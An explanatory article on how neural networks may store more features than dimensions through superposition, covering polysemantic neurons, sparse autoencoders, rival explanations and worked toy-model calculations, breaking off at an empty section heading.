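# How neural networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, and whether superposition explains it

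## What a feature is and what superposition claims

Superposition is a way for a neural network to store features along overlapping directions without losing their values. Researchers proposed it because a layer of a network seems to carry far more concepts than it has dimensions. Related ideas existed earlier in neuroscience, where some theories tie a concept to a combination of active cells rather than to a single cell, and in compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that reconstructs long lists of mostly zeros from a small number of measurements. The modern idea already appears in work by Arora and colleagues and by Goh on embeddings, the vectors that networks assign to words and other inputs. Interest grew after *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on artificial data.

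### Features as directions

A neural network passes its input, such as text or an image, through a series of layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of m numbers called its activation vector. The number m is the layer's width, or its number of dimensions, since m numbers specify a point in m-dimensional space. Each position in the list is a neuron. The simplest way to store concepts would be to give each one its own neuron, so the layer could hold at most m concepts. Neurons in large language models rarely work this way. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties of the input, which is why researchers turned from single neurons to directions in the whole space.

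A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", but the word has no agreed definition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats a feature as a function that assigns a number to every possible text, so a feature exists whether or not any network represents it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a structure inside the network that predicts a concept and causally affects that concept's expression. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions without committing to any, but they wrote with the idea that a feature is something that would get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. The definition determines whether a network that responds to "dog", "poodle" and "dog in the snow" has three features or fewer.

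The linear representation hypothesis concerns the form in which a layer stores features. It holds that the activation vector h is approximately a sum,

h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ,

where fᵢ is the value of feature i on the given input and wᵢ is its feature direction, the vector that the layer adds when the feature is active. On this view a French sentence about a dog produces the "French" vector plus the "dog" vector plus whatever else applies. Word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to single words, supplied the early evidence: subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Only the step from features to activation vector has to be linear. Working out that a sentence is in French may take any amount of non-linear computation beforehand.

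Whether a representation looks linear also depends on which features one tests. The usual example is a network trained on move lists from the board game Othello. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) recounts that linear readouts of the colour of the piece on a square did rather badly, while linear readouts of whether the piece was "mine" or "yours" were almost always right. The survey distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are single directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, while the weak version is nearly impossible to refute because its defender can always reply that a feature that failed the test was not one of the linear ones. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset it applies to.

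Storing a feature and reading it back involve two different vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) treats them as different kinds of mathematical object. Suppose that the direction for "cat" is (1, 0) and the direction for "happy" is (0.6, 0.8). A natural way to read the cat feature is to take the inner product of h with the cat direction, multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results. This gives f_cat + 0.6 f_happy, so a happy text without a cat in it scores 0.6 for cat. The extra term is interference, which is what other active features contribute to the readout of one feature, and it can be positive or negative. Here, the readout vector (1, −0.75) removes it, because its inner product is 1 with the cat direction and 0 with the happy direction. Garg and colleagues use the same two concepts to show that harm comes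 from overlap between one feature's readout vector and another feature's direction, and that two feature directions can lie close together without harm.

This remedy fails when the number of features, d, exceeds the number of dimensions, m. For every linear readout to be exact, the table of inner products between the d readout vectors and the d feature directions must have ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Such a table has rank d, but vectors in m dimensions can only produce a table of rank m or less.

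### The two conditions

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define superposition by two conditions. Each feature's direction must have a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set. And there must be a decoder, meaning any rule that turns the activation vector into estimates of the feature values, that recovers every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance ε. They measure recovery by

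R²ᵢ = 1 − (mean squared error of the estimate of fᵢ) / (variance of fᵢ),

and require R²ᵢ ≥ 1 − ε. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and a decoder that guessed the feature's average every time would score 0. Where a linear decoder reaches the tolerance, they speak of linear superposition. Where only a non-linear decoder does, the superposition is non-linear.

The overlap condition excludes ordinary storage along directions at right angles from the definition of superposition, and the recovery condition excludes sets of directions so crowded that nobody could recover the values.

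The cat and happy directions satisfy this definition with only two features in two dimensions. The question here is about the case with more features than dimensions, d > m, where some overlap is unavoidable. An m-dimensional space holds at most m directions at right angles to one another, because any further direction is a combination of those m and so has a nonzero inner product with at least one of them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that having more features than dimensions forces at least one pair to overlap, but does not force every feature to overlap another or ensure that a decoder can recover the values.

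The number of feature directions is a firmer fact about a network than the angles between them. Elhage and colleagues observe that if you multiply a word embedding by an invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the weights that follow, the network computes exactly the same outputs. Yao and colleagues point out that this change preserves sums of feature directions but not, in general, their angles. A suitable matrix could therefore put the cat and happy directions at right angles, but no matrix can put m + 1 directions in an m-dimensional space all at right angles to one another.

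### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case that shows how recovery can succeed has two features and one dimension, and Shi and colleagues solve it exactly. Each feature is independently active (1) with probability p and inactive (0) otherwise. The first has the direction +1 and the second the direction −1, so the activation vector is a single number, h = f₁ − f₂.

One decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2.

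| f₁, f₂ | Probability | h | ReLU estimates of f₁, f₂ | Best linear estimate of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | p |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | p + 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | p − 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | p |

The ReLU decoder is right in the first three rows. In the last, the two features cancel, h is 0 just as if neither were active, and the decoder returns two zeros. The squared error on each feature is then 1, and this happens with probability p², so the mean squared error is p². A feature that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p). Therefore

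R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is 0 at p = 0.5, about 0.89 at p = 0.1, and about 0.99 at p = 0.01. One dimension comes closer to holding two features as the features become rarer.

The linear decoder does not improve as the features become rarer. Its R² equals the squared correlation between f₁ and h, which is 1/2 for every p because both features contribute equally to the variance of h. When only f₂ is active, h is negative and the right estimate of f₁ is 0, but a straight line that rises with h cannot stay flat over negative values. The two features are therefore in non-linear superposition for any tolerance below one half, once p is small enough. In practice, a feature can get a mediocre score from a linear tool even though the next layer, which has its own non-linearities, could recover it almost perfectly.

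The shared code has an expected squared error of 2p². Giving the dimension to f₁ alone and always reporting f₂ as 0 has an expected squared error of p, so sharing is better whenever p is below 1/2. Shi and colleagues note that this comparison slightly favors sharing, because the alternative could report the average of f₂ instead of 0. That would lower its error to p(1 − p), and sharing would then be better only when p is below 1/3.

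*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same trade-off with three features in two dimensions by assigning red, green and blue to directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of the three colours cancel, so a dark red with one third of full red and nothing else lands on the same point as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If at most two of the three colours are ever present, each point represents only one colour, but salmon and white are excluded because they need all three.

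Both examples depend on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the features are active on any one input. Building on this, Elhage and colleagues proposed that a network places its features along almost perpendicular directions in a space of many dimensions. Each active feature would then look like a faint activation of many others, but a non-linearity could filter out this noise because it is faint and rare. This is the standard account of superposition, in which features are sparse and nearly unrelated, and interference is harmful noise to be minimized.

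### Finding directions in a trained network

The examples start from known directions, but in a trained network the directions have to be estimated. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activation vectors of the first. Its encoder turns h into a list z, usually several times longer than h, in which nearly all entries are zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero entry by a learned direction and adds up the results. In the standard version, as Barez and colleagues describe it, training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values in z, which pushes most entries to zero. The learned directions form a dictionary, and each entry in it is called a latent. Researchers name a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and it may or may not match a feature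 of the network. The residual is the part of h that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The method presupposes the structure it seems to find, because it can only describe h as a sum of a few directions plus a residual.

Results about features support three separate claims. The first is that a feature is decodable, which means that some rule recovers its value from the activation vector. The usual test is a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. A probe can score well by memorising which words carry which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard safeguard, a control task that gives the same words random labels. If the probe does equally well on that task, its score on the real labels is little evidence that the feature is decodable.

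A feature is identified if researchers have found its direction. Decoding does not show that they have, because different dictionaries can fit the same activation vectors. If we mix the feature directions with an invertible matrix and apply its inverse to the feature values, the sum h stays the same. Requiring sparse values narrows the choice of dictionaries, but Yao and colleagues warn that it does not in general leave only one.

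A feature is used if the network's behaviour depends on it, which has to be shown by intervention. A property can be perfectly decodable from the activations and make no difference to the output, and Lee and colleagues find that researchers studying linear representations tend to confuse decodability with use. To test for use, Elazar and colleagues located the direction of a property with a linear probe, removed that direction from the activations and measured how much the model's performance changed. Even a successful intervention may not identify the whole representation. Adding or removing a single direction makes a language model more or less likely to refuse requests, but as Barez and colleagues stress, this does not show that the model represents refusal only in that direction, or that the direction captures refusal completely.

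### Rival explanations

Much of what superposition is supposed to explain has other possible causes, which don't require more features than dimensions. A network may store its features along perpendicular directions that are rotated away from the neurons. If two such directions are rotated 45 degrees from two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions are still perpendicular. Neurons may also come to share features by accident during training. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

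The correlation account, which Prieto and colleagues defend, accepts that features overlap but disputes the reason. It holds that features that occur together lie close together because their interference then helps reconstruction, as when "December" in a text raises the estimate for "Christmas". Other features may be multi-dimensional or lie along curves, so no single direction captures them. The usual example is the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. Yao and colleagues regard such a circle as compatible with linearity because it lies in a two-dimensional plane, which any invertible linear map sends to another plane, but the circle still conflicts with the idea that each feature is one direction. Finally, part of the activation vector may be a dense component that no sum of a few directions captures, however large the dictionary. Several of these accounts could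 be true of the same layer.

Barez and colleagues write that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". People sometimes overstate what the toy networks showed. Elhage and colleagues, who studied them, called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, cite them as proof that superposition occurs "in at least some situations". Ivanitskiy and colleagues, however, see "ample evidence" of superposition beyond toy networks. *Representational Capacity* (2026) argues that features must overlap in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, because sparse autoencoders extracted millions of interpretable features from activation vectors with far fewer dimensions. This follows if each extracted feature is a feature of the network itself. But researchers choose how many features an autoencoder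 can extract, and Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary methods, such as sparse autoencoders, can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

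## Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

Researchers first proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation in machine learning back to Nguyen and colleagues, who described "multifaceted" neurons in 2016. A year later, Olah and colleagues popularised it with a neuron in a vision model that responds to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues describe a similar case in BERT, an early language model. The sentences that most activate its neuron 221 suggest one concept in one collection of texts and a different concept in another. Such neurons are common. Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron among those they inspected in a small language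 model, according to Lawrence Chan's *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*.

In the best-known attempt to measure the problem, OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations in 2023 for the 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model. According to Chan, the explanations captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent. Any of the others may respond to several unrelated things, but it may also respond to one thing that is hard to put into words, or GPT-4 may have missed the pattern.

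*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30 per cent of GPT-2's neurons with the highest activations for each class in a dataset. In IMDB, a collection of film reviews classed as favourable or unfavourable, more than 60 per cent of the selected neurons were the same for both classes. The study treats this overlap as a high degree of polysemanticity, but favourable and unfavourable reviews have a great deal in common, and a neuron that responds to talk about films would be selected for both.

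### From polysemantic neurons to superposition

The argument from these neurons to superposition has three premises:

1. Some neurons respond to properties that are unrelated to each other.
2. The layer represents each of these properties as a feature with its own direction.
3. A network with enough neurons would give each feature a neuron of its own.

If all three are true, the layer has more features than neurons, so some feature directions must overlap. This alone does not show whether a decoder can recover the feature values.

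Superposition implies that some neurons are polysemantic. If m neurons hold more than m features, each with a nonzero direction, at least one neuron must take part in two or more of them. Elhage and colleagues called agreement with observations of polysemanticity the best validation of their toy networks. That agreement is weaker evidence if other explanations also predict polysemantic neurons.

### Whether the responses are unrelated

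Researchers usually label a neuron by reading the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that this method can make a neuron in BERT appear to encode one simple concept when it actually encodes something far more complex. They found the same illusion with linear combinations of activations. They attribute this to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and to the fact that common text collections cover only a narrow slice of possible English sentences.

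Coherent sets of top examples are thus poor evidence that a neuron stands for one concept or several. The "neurons" in this study, however, are coordinates of BERT's final-layer output for a marker at the start of the text. They don't pass through a non-linearity of their own, so training is less likely to line features up with them. But Szegedy and colleagues had reported a similar problem in 2013 for vision models, whose individual neurons looked no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons.

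A neuron may also respond to a word rather than to what the word means. If it fires for "bank" in a sentence about lending and in a sentence about a river, standard measures count two unrelated concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested how often this happens. They took 407 ambiguous words from a corpus in which people had marked the sense of each word, built pairs of sentences, and measured how similar the neurons' activations were at the target words. Their score is

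R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word and meaning − different word and meaning),

where each phrase stands for the average similarity of such pairs. A positive score means that a shared word produces more overlap than a shared meaning. The score was positive in all nine language models they tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth.

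Among the neurons that a standard score flagged as polysemantic in GPT-2, about 57 per cent of the activating pairs in this dataset shared a word form. Yet when Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the score for neurons that detect word forms, only 10.4 per cent of the flagged neurons, averaged over layers, were no longer flagged. They call this a conservative lower bound because the correction covers just the 50 strongest detectors for each word. They attribute the remaining cases to superposition, but this does not follow, because those neurons may mix features for other reasons. The newest of the nine models in the study, Llama 2, dates from 2023.

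### Perpendicular directions that miss the neurons

Suppose that a layer has two neurons and stores two features. With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each neuron responds to one feature. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees. They become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), where 0.71 is short for 1/√2, and the activations of the two neurons are

n₁ = 0.71 f₁ − 0.71 f₂

n₂ = 0.71 f₁ + 0.71 f₂.

Both neurons now respond to both features, but the two directions do not overlap, because their inner product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. A linear readout recovers both values exactly, as f₁ = 0.71(n₁ + n₂) and f₂ = 0.71(n₂ − n₁), however often the features occur together. With only two features in two dimensions, there is no superposition. Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, name rotation as a cause of polysemantic neurons and then set it aside. Olah (2023),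 in *Distributed Representations*, calls the rotated case trivial because it leaves the geometry unchanged. The inference still fails here, because its third premise is false.

Rotation can explain mixed responses better in some layers than in others. Without a non-linearity that acts on each neuron separately, features have no reason to align with neurons, so mixed responses are expected. A ReLU encourages this alignment during training. It also rules out the code above, because n₁ would have to be negative when only f₂ is active. Two feature directions that share a neuron can be perpendicular only if some neuron's activation rises with one feature and falls with the other, and a ReLU neuron's activation can fall only if it is already above zero.

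Chan still sees reasons why features might not align with ReLU neurons. Training may settle on a good but not the best solution. Two properties that usually occur together may share a neuron because the network needs only a weighted combination of them, though Chan doubts that this explains the clearest cases in language models. Some computations also require neurons to mix their inputs. Because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, a network can multiply two numbers by approximating two squares and subtracting one from the other. A network with four ReLU neurons that Chan trained to multiply worked roughly this way. Someone who varied x and y one at a time would find neurons that fire when either is large and might call them polysemantic, although the problem involves only two quantities. Chan concedes that one could equally call x + y and x − y the natural features, in which case the neurons only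 look mixed.

### Sharing by accident

Features can also come to share a neuron by chance and stay there. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024). A preliminary write-up, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes this process in a small autoencoder with d features and at least as many neurons. Each training input has exactly one active feature. The decoder reuses the encoder's weights and applies a ReLU, so when feature i is active, the output for feature j is ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ).

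Reconstruction is perfect if every direction has length 1 and no two directions have a positive inner product. Giving each feature its own neuron satisfies this. So does putting two features on one neuron with opposite signs, because their inner product is −1 and the ReLU turns it into zero. The starting weights decide which of these solutions training reaches:

- At the start, each feature has a random weight on every neuron.
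- A penalty on the sum of absolute activations shrinks every weight at the same rate λ. The pressure to reconstruct makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, at the rate 1 − ‖wᵢ‖². Weights above λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) therefore grow, while smaller ones shrink.
- As the direction approaches length 1, this threshold rises, until only one neuron still carries the feature. It is usually the one on which the feature had its largest starting weight.
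- Two features have their largest weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If the weights have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one of them is pushed off the neuron. If the signs differ, the ReLU removes the interference and nothing separates the two.

With d features and m neurons, there are about d²/2 pairs of features, and each pair ends up sharing a neuron with probability 1/(2m), so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about d²/(4m). Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed well with this formula. It gives 64 polysemantic neurons in the narrowest network and 4 in the widest, which has sixteen times as many neurons as features.

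Lecomte and colleagues name noise in the neurons as another cause, so the penalty is not essential. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) mentions a related proposal that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, encourages redundant representations.

Two features that share a neuron in this way have overlapping directions, unlike the rotated pair, and the ReLU recovers both. They meet both conditions in Prieto and colleagues' definition of superposition. But the layer had enough dimensions to give them non-overlapping directions, so their overlap isn't evidence that features outnumber dimensions.

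A commenter on the write-up objected that the result depends on features never occurring together, and predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, probably to zero, if they occurred together often enough. Two features with opposite signs cancel when both are active, as they do when two features share one dimension, and a network with spare neurons could avoid that error. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. Chan adds that there is little pressure during training to correct rare errors. In Chan's experiments with small ReLU networks, even networks wide enough to reach zero error kept polysemantic neurons, although a solution with one feature per neuron existed. This makes the mechanism plausible, but all the evidence comes from toy networks, and the researchers note that the activation penalty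 is not very common in practice.

### Features that are not directions

The second premise fails if the layer does not store each property as a direction. Chan cites an experiment from *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* on InceptionV1, an image classifier. If features are directions and their values are amounts along those directions, multiplying an activation vector by a constant should strengthen or weaken every feature in the same proportion. In InceptionV1, rescaling one layer's activations could change the label from "cougar" to "fire screen", or from "Shetland sheepdog" to "dishrag". So the vector's length, as well as its direction, affected how later layers processed it. Chan cautions that this may not apply to modern transformers, which normalise their activations differently. Chan also regards the success of linear probes and steering as evidence that networks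 store a lot of information linearly.

A network could also work without features in any useful sense. Theorists have built networks that look up memorised answers by extracting single bits from the binary form of a number. A layer that worked this way would hold a dense binary code for each input, and its neurons would respond to unrelated inputs. The known constructions tend to need extremely large or small weights, and Chan doubts that training would produce them. Something similar is still conceivable when a network memorises a lot of patternless data.

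Chan's post shows that polysemanticity does not by itself imply superposition. It does not demonstrate polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, or establish how many neurons are polysemantic for other reasons. Chan thinks superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity researchers observe.

### Composition and superposition

Whether a neuron looks polysemantic also depends on which features one expects to find. Olah's note illustrates this with coloured shapes, an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen possible objects. A "local" code uses sixteen neurons, one for each object. A compositional code uses eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a red circle activates "red" and "circle". A dense code numbers the objects in binary and uses only four neurons, each active for eight objects that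 may share neither colour nor shape.

People call both the compositional and the dense code "distributed", because several neurons together represent one object. Olah argues that this conflates two competing strategies. If features combine freely, m neurons can represent only m of them. If only one item is present at a time, the number of items they can represent grows exponentially with m, but a linear readout can no longer pick out most of the colours or shapes. Sparse features allow a mixture of the two strategies. Thorpe's "semi-distributed" code represents green with neurons A and B together and square with D and E together, so colours share neurons with other colours and shapes with other shapes.

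Only the codes that share neurons in this way involve superposition. The compositional code does not, but its "red" neuron responds to red circles, red squares and red triangles, so someone who treated whole objects as the features would mistakenly count several features on one neuron. Someone could make the reverse mistake with the local code, where a linear probe can find "red" by adding up the neurons for red objects. Olah would not say that this code has a "red" feature.

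Neuroscientists have a similar debate about cells that respond to several variables at once, a property called mixed selectivity. Chan dates the discussion to the 1960s and the first systematic measurements to the late 2000s. In 2013 Rigotti and colleagues argued from studies of monkey prefrontal cortex that cells responding to combinations of variables are useful because a later cell can take a weighted sum of their responses to pick out combinations that no weighted sum of the separate variables could isolate. This kind of mixing spreads a few variables over more dimensions, whereas superposition fits many features into fewer dimensions. In 2015 Orhan and Ma showed that some ways of mixing the responses to several stimuli make the stimuli much harder to tell apart. Mixed neurons therefore occur in the brain too, but their presence there doesn't favor any one explanation of them.

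### Telling the explanations apart

Widening the layer would help show whether features share neurons by accident or because there are too few neurons. If a shortage of neurons is the only cause, sharing should stop once the layer has as many neurons as features. *Incidental polysemanticity* found that accidental sharing in a toy network declines much more slowly, lasting until the number of neurons is roughly the square of the number of features. This test is harder to apply to a trained language model, because nobody knows how many features it has, and a wider model may learn more of them.

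The same write-up proposes duplicating a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training. If two features shared the neuron by accident, each copy might come to represent one of them. The write-up reports no such experiment, and the result would be ambiguous, because duplication also gives the layer an extra neuron. The features might then separate even if they had shared a neuron because the layer had too few.

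Co-occurrence is easier to check. If properties share a neuron because they are correlated, they should appear together in the training data more often than they would by chance. Under both the standard account of superposition and the accidental account, they should rarely appear together.

One way to tell rotation from superposition is to look for directions that each carry a single concept, and then count them. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such directions in 2023 in Pythia, a family of language models. Chan reports that they recovered concepts cleanly from combinations of polysemantic neurons, using probes restricted to a few neurons at a time. Rotation and superposition both predict this result. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues also found that early layers tend to hold many features in superposition, while middle layers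 include neurons dedicated to high-level features. Some of this difference may come from word forms, since Ait Hou and Hwa found that word forms account for a larger share of the overlap in early layers than in other layers.

To show that a layer with m dimensions stores more than m features, researchers must count the features that one decoder recovers from it. Shi and colleagues point out that a collection of neuron labels doesn't establish this number or the angles between the feature directions. Counting is straightforward in a toy network, where the experimenter chooses the features, but in a trained language model it requires a list of features to look for.

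## A small network that stores more features than it has dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen, so they could see which features a network kept, where it stored them and what it lost.

### The data and the network

Each input is a list f of d numbers, one per feature. A feature is active with probability p. Its value is a random number between 0 and 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not. The features are independent of one another. Each has an importance Iᵢ, which sets how heavily errors on that feature count. Elhage and colleagues meant these choices to mimic real data, in which useful features far outnumber neurons, some features matter more than others, and most features are absent most of the time. For instance, most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King.

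The network squeezes the d values into m numbers and then tries to rebuild them:

h = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The columns of W are the feature directions wᵢ. To estimate feature i, the network takes the inner product of h with wᵢ, adds a learned bias bᵢ and applies the ReLU. Its weights are "tied", meaning that the same directions serve for storing and for reading. Training minimises the average of

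L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)².

In the smallest demonstration, a network has two dimensions in which to represent five features of decreasing importance. If the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. If each feature is zero 80 per cent of the time, the network stores four of them in two pairs, and the two features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stores all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behave similarly.

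A version without the ReLU never does this. However rare the features are, it keeps the m most important ones at right angles and ignores the rest. Elhage and colleagues explain why with a formula adapted from earlier work on linear networks, whose loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)².

The first sum falls as more features get a direction of length 1. The second sum is interference, and it grows with every overlap, positive or negative. In a linear network, this interference always outweighs the gain from storing more features than there are dimensions.

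The ReLU changes the second sum. When feature i is the only active one and has the value 1, the error on feature j becomes Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)², so a negative overlap adds no error. A slightly negative bias also cancels small positive overlaps. It lowers the estimates of active features too, but lengthening their directions can partly offset this. Interference then causes most of its error when several features are active together, which is uncommon if p is small.

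### Dedicated, shared or dropped

Elhage and colleagues studied networks with two features and one dimension to see when a feature loses its own dimension. They varied p, and they varied the importance I of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first. They trained ten networks for each setting. Such a network can sensibly represent only the first feature, represent only the second, or store both in opposite directions.

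The comparison works like the earlier one for features that are either 0 or 1, except that these features also take values in between. If the network drops the second feature and always reports its average, the error is the feature's variance times its importance, I(p/3 − p²/4). If it stores the two in opposite directions, errors arise only when both are active, and each estimate is then off by the smaller of the two values. The square of that smaller value averages 1/6, so the cost is (1 + I)p²/6. For I ≤ 1, sharing is therefore better when

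p < 4I / (2 + 5I).

Two equally important features should share a dimension whenever p is below 4/7 (about 0.57). If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, they should share only when p is below 0.16. Above that, the network does better by dropping the second feature. If the second feature is more important, the same rule applies with the two features swapped.

The trained networks fell into the same three regions, with sharp boundaries between them. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. The lowest possible loss varies continuously across a boundary, but the arrangement that achieves it switches abruptly.

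They found a similar shift in single neurons after adding a ReLU to the hidden layer. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature when features were common. As features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, and both kinds could exist in the same network. The weakness of this version is that the hidden ReLU doesn't help the network, which bypasses it when possible, for example through a positive bias that keeps every neuron above zero. The researchers therefore turned to computing absolute values, a task that needs the non-linearity.

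### The triangle by hand

Three features in two dimensions can share the plane equally, with directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Each direction has length 1, and any two have an inner product of −1/2. With no bias, the reading for feature 1 is therefore f₁ − f₂/2 − f₃/2, and the readings for the other two features have the same form.

| Feature values | Readings before the ReLU | Estimates |
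|---|---|---|
| (a, 0, 0) | (a, −a/2, −a/2) | (a, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, −1) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network recovers a single active feature exactly, whatever its value. With two active features, it picks out the right ones but halves their values. With all three fully active, the directions cancel and the output is the same as when no feature is active.

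h determines all three values as long as at least one is known to be zero, as with red, green and blue earlier. A better decoder could then recover them by subtracting the lowest reading from each reading and multiplying by 2/3, which gives (1, 1, 0) in the second row. If all three may be active, no decoder can reliably recover them from h.

Elhage and colleagues describe the triangle as three perpendicular axes after a projection that removes the direction (1, 1, 1). If a network must lose one direction, and its features are sparse and equally important, this is the best one to lose, because an input lies along it only when all three features are active.

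### How much of a dimension a feature gets

To measure how far a feature shares its space, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself has Dᵢ = 1, and a feature the network has dropped has 0. In the triangle, each feature gets 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The regular shapes give simple fractions, equal to the number of dimensions divided by the number of features:

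| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Inner products between different directions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |

When the researchers trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at these values. Another cluster, at 3/8, corresponds to the square antiprism, an arrangement of eight points in three dimensions. The 30-dimensional space had split into small subspaces at right angles to one another, each holding one of these shapes, so features in different subspaces did not interfere. For example, five features in three dimensions formed a triangle with shares of 2/3 and a pair with shares of 1/2, rather than getting 3/5 each. During training, the loss dropped suddenly when features jumped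 from one share to another.

The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem of how charges that repel each other spread out on a sphere. This is because, if the stored features all have directions of length 1 and no bias, only the interference between points on a sphere is left to minimise.

Making the features unequal distorts the shapes. In a pentagon of features that are each active 5 per cent of the time, making one feature more frequent pushes the other four away from it. Making it rarer lets them move closer, until the pentagon collapses into two opposite pairs and the network stops representing the rare feature. Correlations between features also change the geometry. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was partly peculiar to their model.

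### Sparsity or heavy tails

Scherlis and colleagues asked in 2022 which property of the data makes sharing worthwhile. They used a different toy network, whose neurons square their inputs, and trained it to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ². The property they identified was kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable's distance from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. Kurtosis is high when a variable is usually close to its mean but occasionally far from it.

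For independent features with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis κ, the expected loss is

(κ − 1) Σᵢ (vᵢ − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

provided the network also learns a suitable constant. Again the first sum measures how badly the network represents each feature, and the second measures interference. A higher kurtosis makes the first sum count for more. Take two features with v = 1 and a single neuron. Giving the neuron to one of them costs κ − 1. The best way of sharing it equally costs 4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1). Sharing is better exactly when κ is greater than 3, which is the kurtosis of a normal distribution.

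Sparse features meet this condition easily. A feature that is +1 or −1 with total probability p, and 0 otherwise, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so it qualifies when p is below 1/3. Features don't have to be strictly sparse, though, since a variable with a Laplace distribution has a kurtosis of 6 and is almost never exactly zero. In this model, large values only have to be rare enough that they seldom coincide. As in the ReLU network, the best solution gives the most important features their own dimensions, lets less important ones share, and ignores the least important.

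### Why the shapes are regular

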